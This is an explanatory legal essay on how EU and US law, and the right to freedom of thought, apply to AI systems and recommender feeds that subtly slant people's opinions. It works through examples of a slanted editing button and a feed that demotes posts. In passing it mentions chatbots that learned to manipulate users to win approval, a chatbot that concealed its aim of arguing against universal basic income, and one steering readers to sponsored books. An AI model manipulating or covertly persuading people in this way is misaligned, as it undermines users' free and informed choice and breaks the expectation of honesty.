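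A purposefully manipulative technique is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias. It can be covered even if people know about it, provided they can't resist it. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission includes software that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned to get good feedback by manipulating users, as the chatbots trained on simulated users' approval did. It excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the company took suitable precautions.

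Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot's accidental errors usually don't count as deceptive if its maker has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as elections.

For the third condition, the Commission borrows from consumer law. Regulators consider how the technique would probably affect an average member of the group it targets, and they don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour has already changed. If the software tailors its messages to each person, regulators can consider its effect on a particular individual instead. The effect must be substantial. Interference with how people form opinions can count, but the Act refers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. If Ben feels slightly warmer towards the other party and never acts on it, this condition probably isn't met.

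The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that urges people to exercise without rest or water until somebody has a heart attack. It would allow a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help smokers quit, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. On this point, the law conflicts with the argument that manipulation wrongs people even when it does them good.

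### Where lawful persuasion ends

The Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to weigh what they are told. Such persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself, and consent can make unusual methods acceptable. For example, a language course could use subliminal techniques if it told its students and they freely agreed.

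This leaves a wide range of practices that are neither persuasion nor banned. The chatbot that argued against universal basic income hid its aim, so it doesn't fit the Commission's description of persuasion. But Article 5 probably wouldn't prohibit a commercial version, because it would be hard to show that the chatbot had caused anyone significant harm.

Suppose, then, that the button Ana used to make her post friendlier also makes posts slightly more favourable to closing the high street. The slant might be deliberate or an accident of training:

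| Condition | Deliberate slant | Accidental slant |
|---|---|---|
| AI system supplied or used | Yes | Yes |
| Prohibited technique | Probably | Probably not, if the operator took precautions |
| Material distortion of a decision | Probably not | Probably not |
| Significant harm | No | No |

A deliberate slant looks like a prohibited technique, because the operator promised a change of tone and secretly changed the opinion too. But Ana sees the new version before publishing and can reject it. Ben reads a post slightly more favourable than the one she wrote, which is too small a change to destroy his ability to make an informed decision. Neither suffers physical, psychological or financial injury.

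The operator's critics could reply that a small slant matters because it affects so many people. The Commission does tell regulators to consider scale, cumulative effects and indirect harm to society. But it also says the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant", which makes it difficult to build a case on negligible effects, even across a million people. This is a serious limitation here, because most of the effects researchers have measured are small for each person and would matter mainly in total.

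Nobody knows how strictly regulators will apply these rules. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, focuses less on injuries to individuals. Article 25 forbids platforms to design or run their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025 the Commission made its first decision that a platform had broken the Act, and fined X €120 million. One breach was X's blue checkmark, which anyone could buy and which misled users about whether X had verified an account.

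Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms of service which main criteria their recommender systems use, why those criteria matter, and what options users have, if any, for changing them. Ben could learn from this that his network gives replies more weight than likes. He wouldn't learn how the resulting feed affects his opinions, which the company running it may not know either.

Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict what somebody is like or will do. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make this option easier to find and to stop Facebook and Instagram from switching people back to the profiled feed. Meta said it would appeal.

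The option gives people some control, but it may not undo a feed's political influence, since switching off X's algorithm left users' opinions unchanged. A feed without profiling can also be slanted, because an operator could demote the shopkeepers' posts for everyone without knowing anything about Ben.

Articles 34 and 35 come closest to addressing small effects on many people. They require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including negative effects on civic discourse, elections and mental well-being. The platforms must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. That access would help outsiders measure what people saw, but the access rule doesn't require companies to assign users to different feeds at random, as the best experiments do.

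### Is slanted rewording legal?

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who measured the slant in AI-edited posts, argue that such slant is "still legal" in the EU. They think the Digital Services Act's systemic risk rules might apply in principle, but nobody has yet shown that such edits damage civic discourse or change votes. Courts might also decline to treat a biased edit as misinformation if it contains nothing false. The researchers doubt that the EU would enforce the rules against American companies in the current political climate.

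They find the AI Act no more helpful. Makers of general-purpose AI models must document how they trained and tested them, but it is unclear whether they must test for slanted edits. Makers of the most powerful models must also reduce systemic risks, but slanted editing probably doesn't count as one. The Act requires labels on AI-generated text only when it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and exempts text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for.

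The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or referendums as "high-risk", so their makers must manage risks, test for bias and allow human oversight. An editing button isn't intended for that purpose, but the classification might apply if an operator deliberately slanted one before a referendum. The classification would regulate the button without banning it.

One part of their account is wrong. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI Act as "not yet in force", but most of it already applies. The official timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

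| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, including manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, including most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems such as those meant to influence elections | 2 December 2027 |

The last date is later than the EU first planned. A law amending the AI Act has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It also gave companies with older generative systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That duty may not cover Ana's button, because the Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing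 or don't substantially alter what the user wrote. A slight change of opinion might therefore need marking only if it counts as "substantial".

Tsirtsis and colleagues also leave out the ban on manipulation, the most obvious provision to consider. Their criticism of the law still holds when the ban is included, because a slight slant fails at least the requirement of significant harm. Their conclusion is probably right for most slanted edits, but the reason is that the rules don't fit the problem, and little will change when more of the Act applies.

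### Freedom of thought

Human rights law protects the mind itself rather than listing prohibited injuries. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty adopted in 1966, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions without interference and, separately, the right to express them.

Governments may restrict expression if the law provides for the restriction and it is necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting other people's reputations or public order. They may also restrict how people act on their beliefs, but they may never restrict thought, even in a national emergency. The usual justification is that a thought harms nobody until the person thinking it speaks or acts, so there is no harm that could justify restricting it. A government that could punish or rewrite thoughts would also make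 the other freedoms worthless, since people would be free to express only the thoughts it had given them.

Because the right is absolute, a court can't excuse a violation by pointing to its benefits. That makes the definition of a violation crucial. If it included every hidden influence on people's thinking, much advertising and much ordinary tact would be illegal.

In a 2021 report to the General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, tried to set out what the right to freedom of thought contains. He identified four parts: nobody should be made to reveal their thoughts, be punished for them, or have them altered by impermissible means, and governments should maintain conditions in which people can think freely. Torture and forced re-education are clear violations. For less extreme influence, he discussed whether the person had consented,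 whether the influence was concealed or harmful, and whether the influencer had much more power.

The silent feed that demotes hostile posts does badly on the first three. Ben hasn't meaningfully agreed to it, he can't see it, and the network knows far more about him than he knows about its software. It's doubtful that the feed harms him, and Shaheed noted that people disagree about whether a violation requires harm. His report is influential but not binding, and courts have rarely had to decide what freedom of thought means apart from religion. The treaty binds governments, so Ben couldn't use it to sue the network directly and would have to argue that his government had failed to protect him.

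### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains how the proposal would extend the Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces, which covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Article 10 of the proposal would apply to any business that deals with consumers through an online interface. It would list designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. The ban wouldn't require significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread violations.

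The proposal concerns people as consumers. It might cover the chatbot that steered readers towards sponsored books, but changing Ben's view of the high street isn't in itself a commercial practice. However, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". A feed that manipulated Ben into reading for another hour could then break the law whatever it did to his politics, so any protection of his opinions would be incidental.

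Sibony and colleagues think it is still unclear how well the proposal would protect people from AI agents. The Commission also dropped part of its own preferred plan, a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments have taken a position yet, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the final law entered into force.

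### Free speech in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so an operator that advertised its editing button as neutral while deliberately slanting it would risk action by the commission. The offence would be the false claim, not the effect on anybody's opinions. In 2019 and again in 2021, senators proposed a Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which would have made large platforms offer a feed that used no personal data except what people had knowingly provided for that purpose. Neither bill became law.

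Some states have gone further. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 has a section on "manipulation of human behavior", but it covers only AI systems developed or deployed with the aim of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that limit showing children "addictive" personalised feeds without a parent's consent. Both laws target compulsive use and do not cover influence on adults' political opinions.

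Any broader law would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms that select and order posts by their own standards are like newspaper editors, and that governments may not override their choices to achieve a better balance of opinion. The Court left open whether the same protection applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand for now, partly because the answer depends on how each algorithm works.

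In America, an operator that deliberately demotes the shopkeepers' posts because it favours the closure has a strong claim to protection, since it is expressing a view. The claim would be weaker if its software demoted the same posts merely because that kept people reading. Under Europe's AI Act, by contrast, the deliberate slant is the easier of the two to condemn.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Even if courts eventually decide that it isn't, a ban on persuasive answers could infringe users' own right to receive information.

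A law requiring disclosure can face the same objection as a law banning a feed, though it seems less intrusive. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the law probably forced companies to speak on controversial subjects. A law making Ben's network publish its ranking criteria might survive if it required only plain facts, but one making the network call its feed manipulative probably wouldn't.
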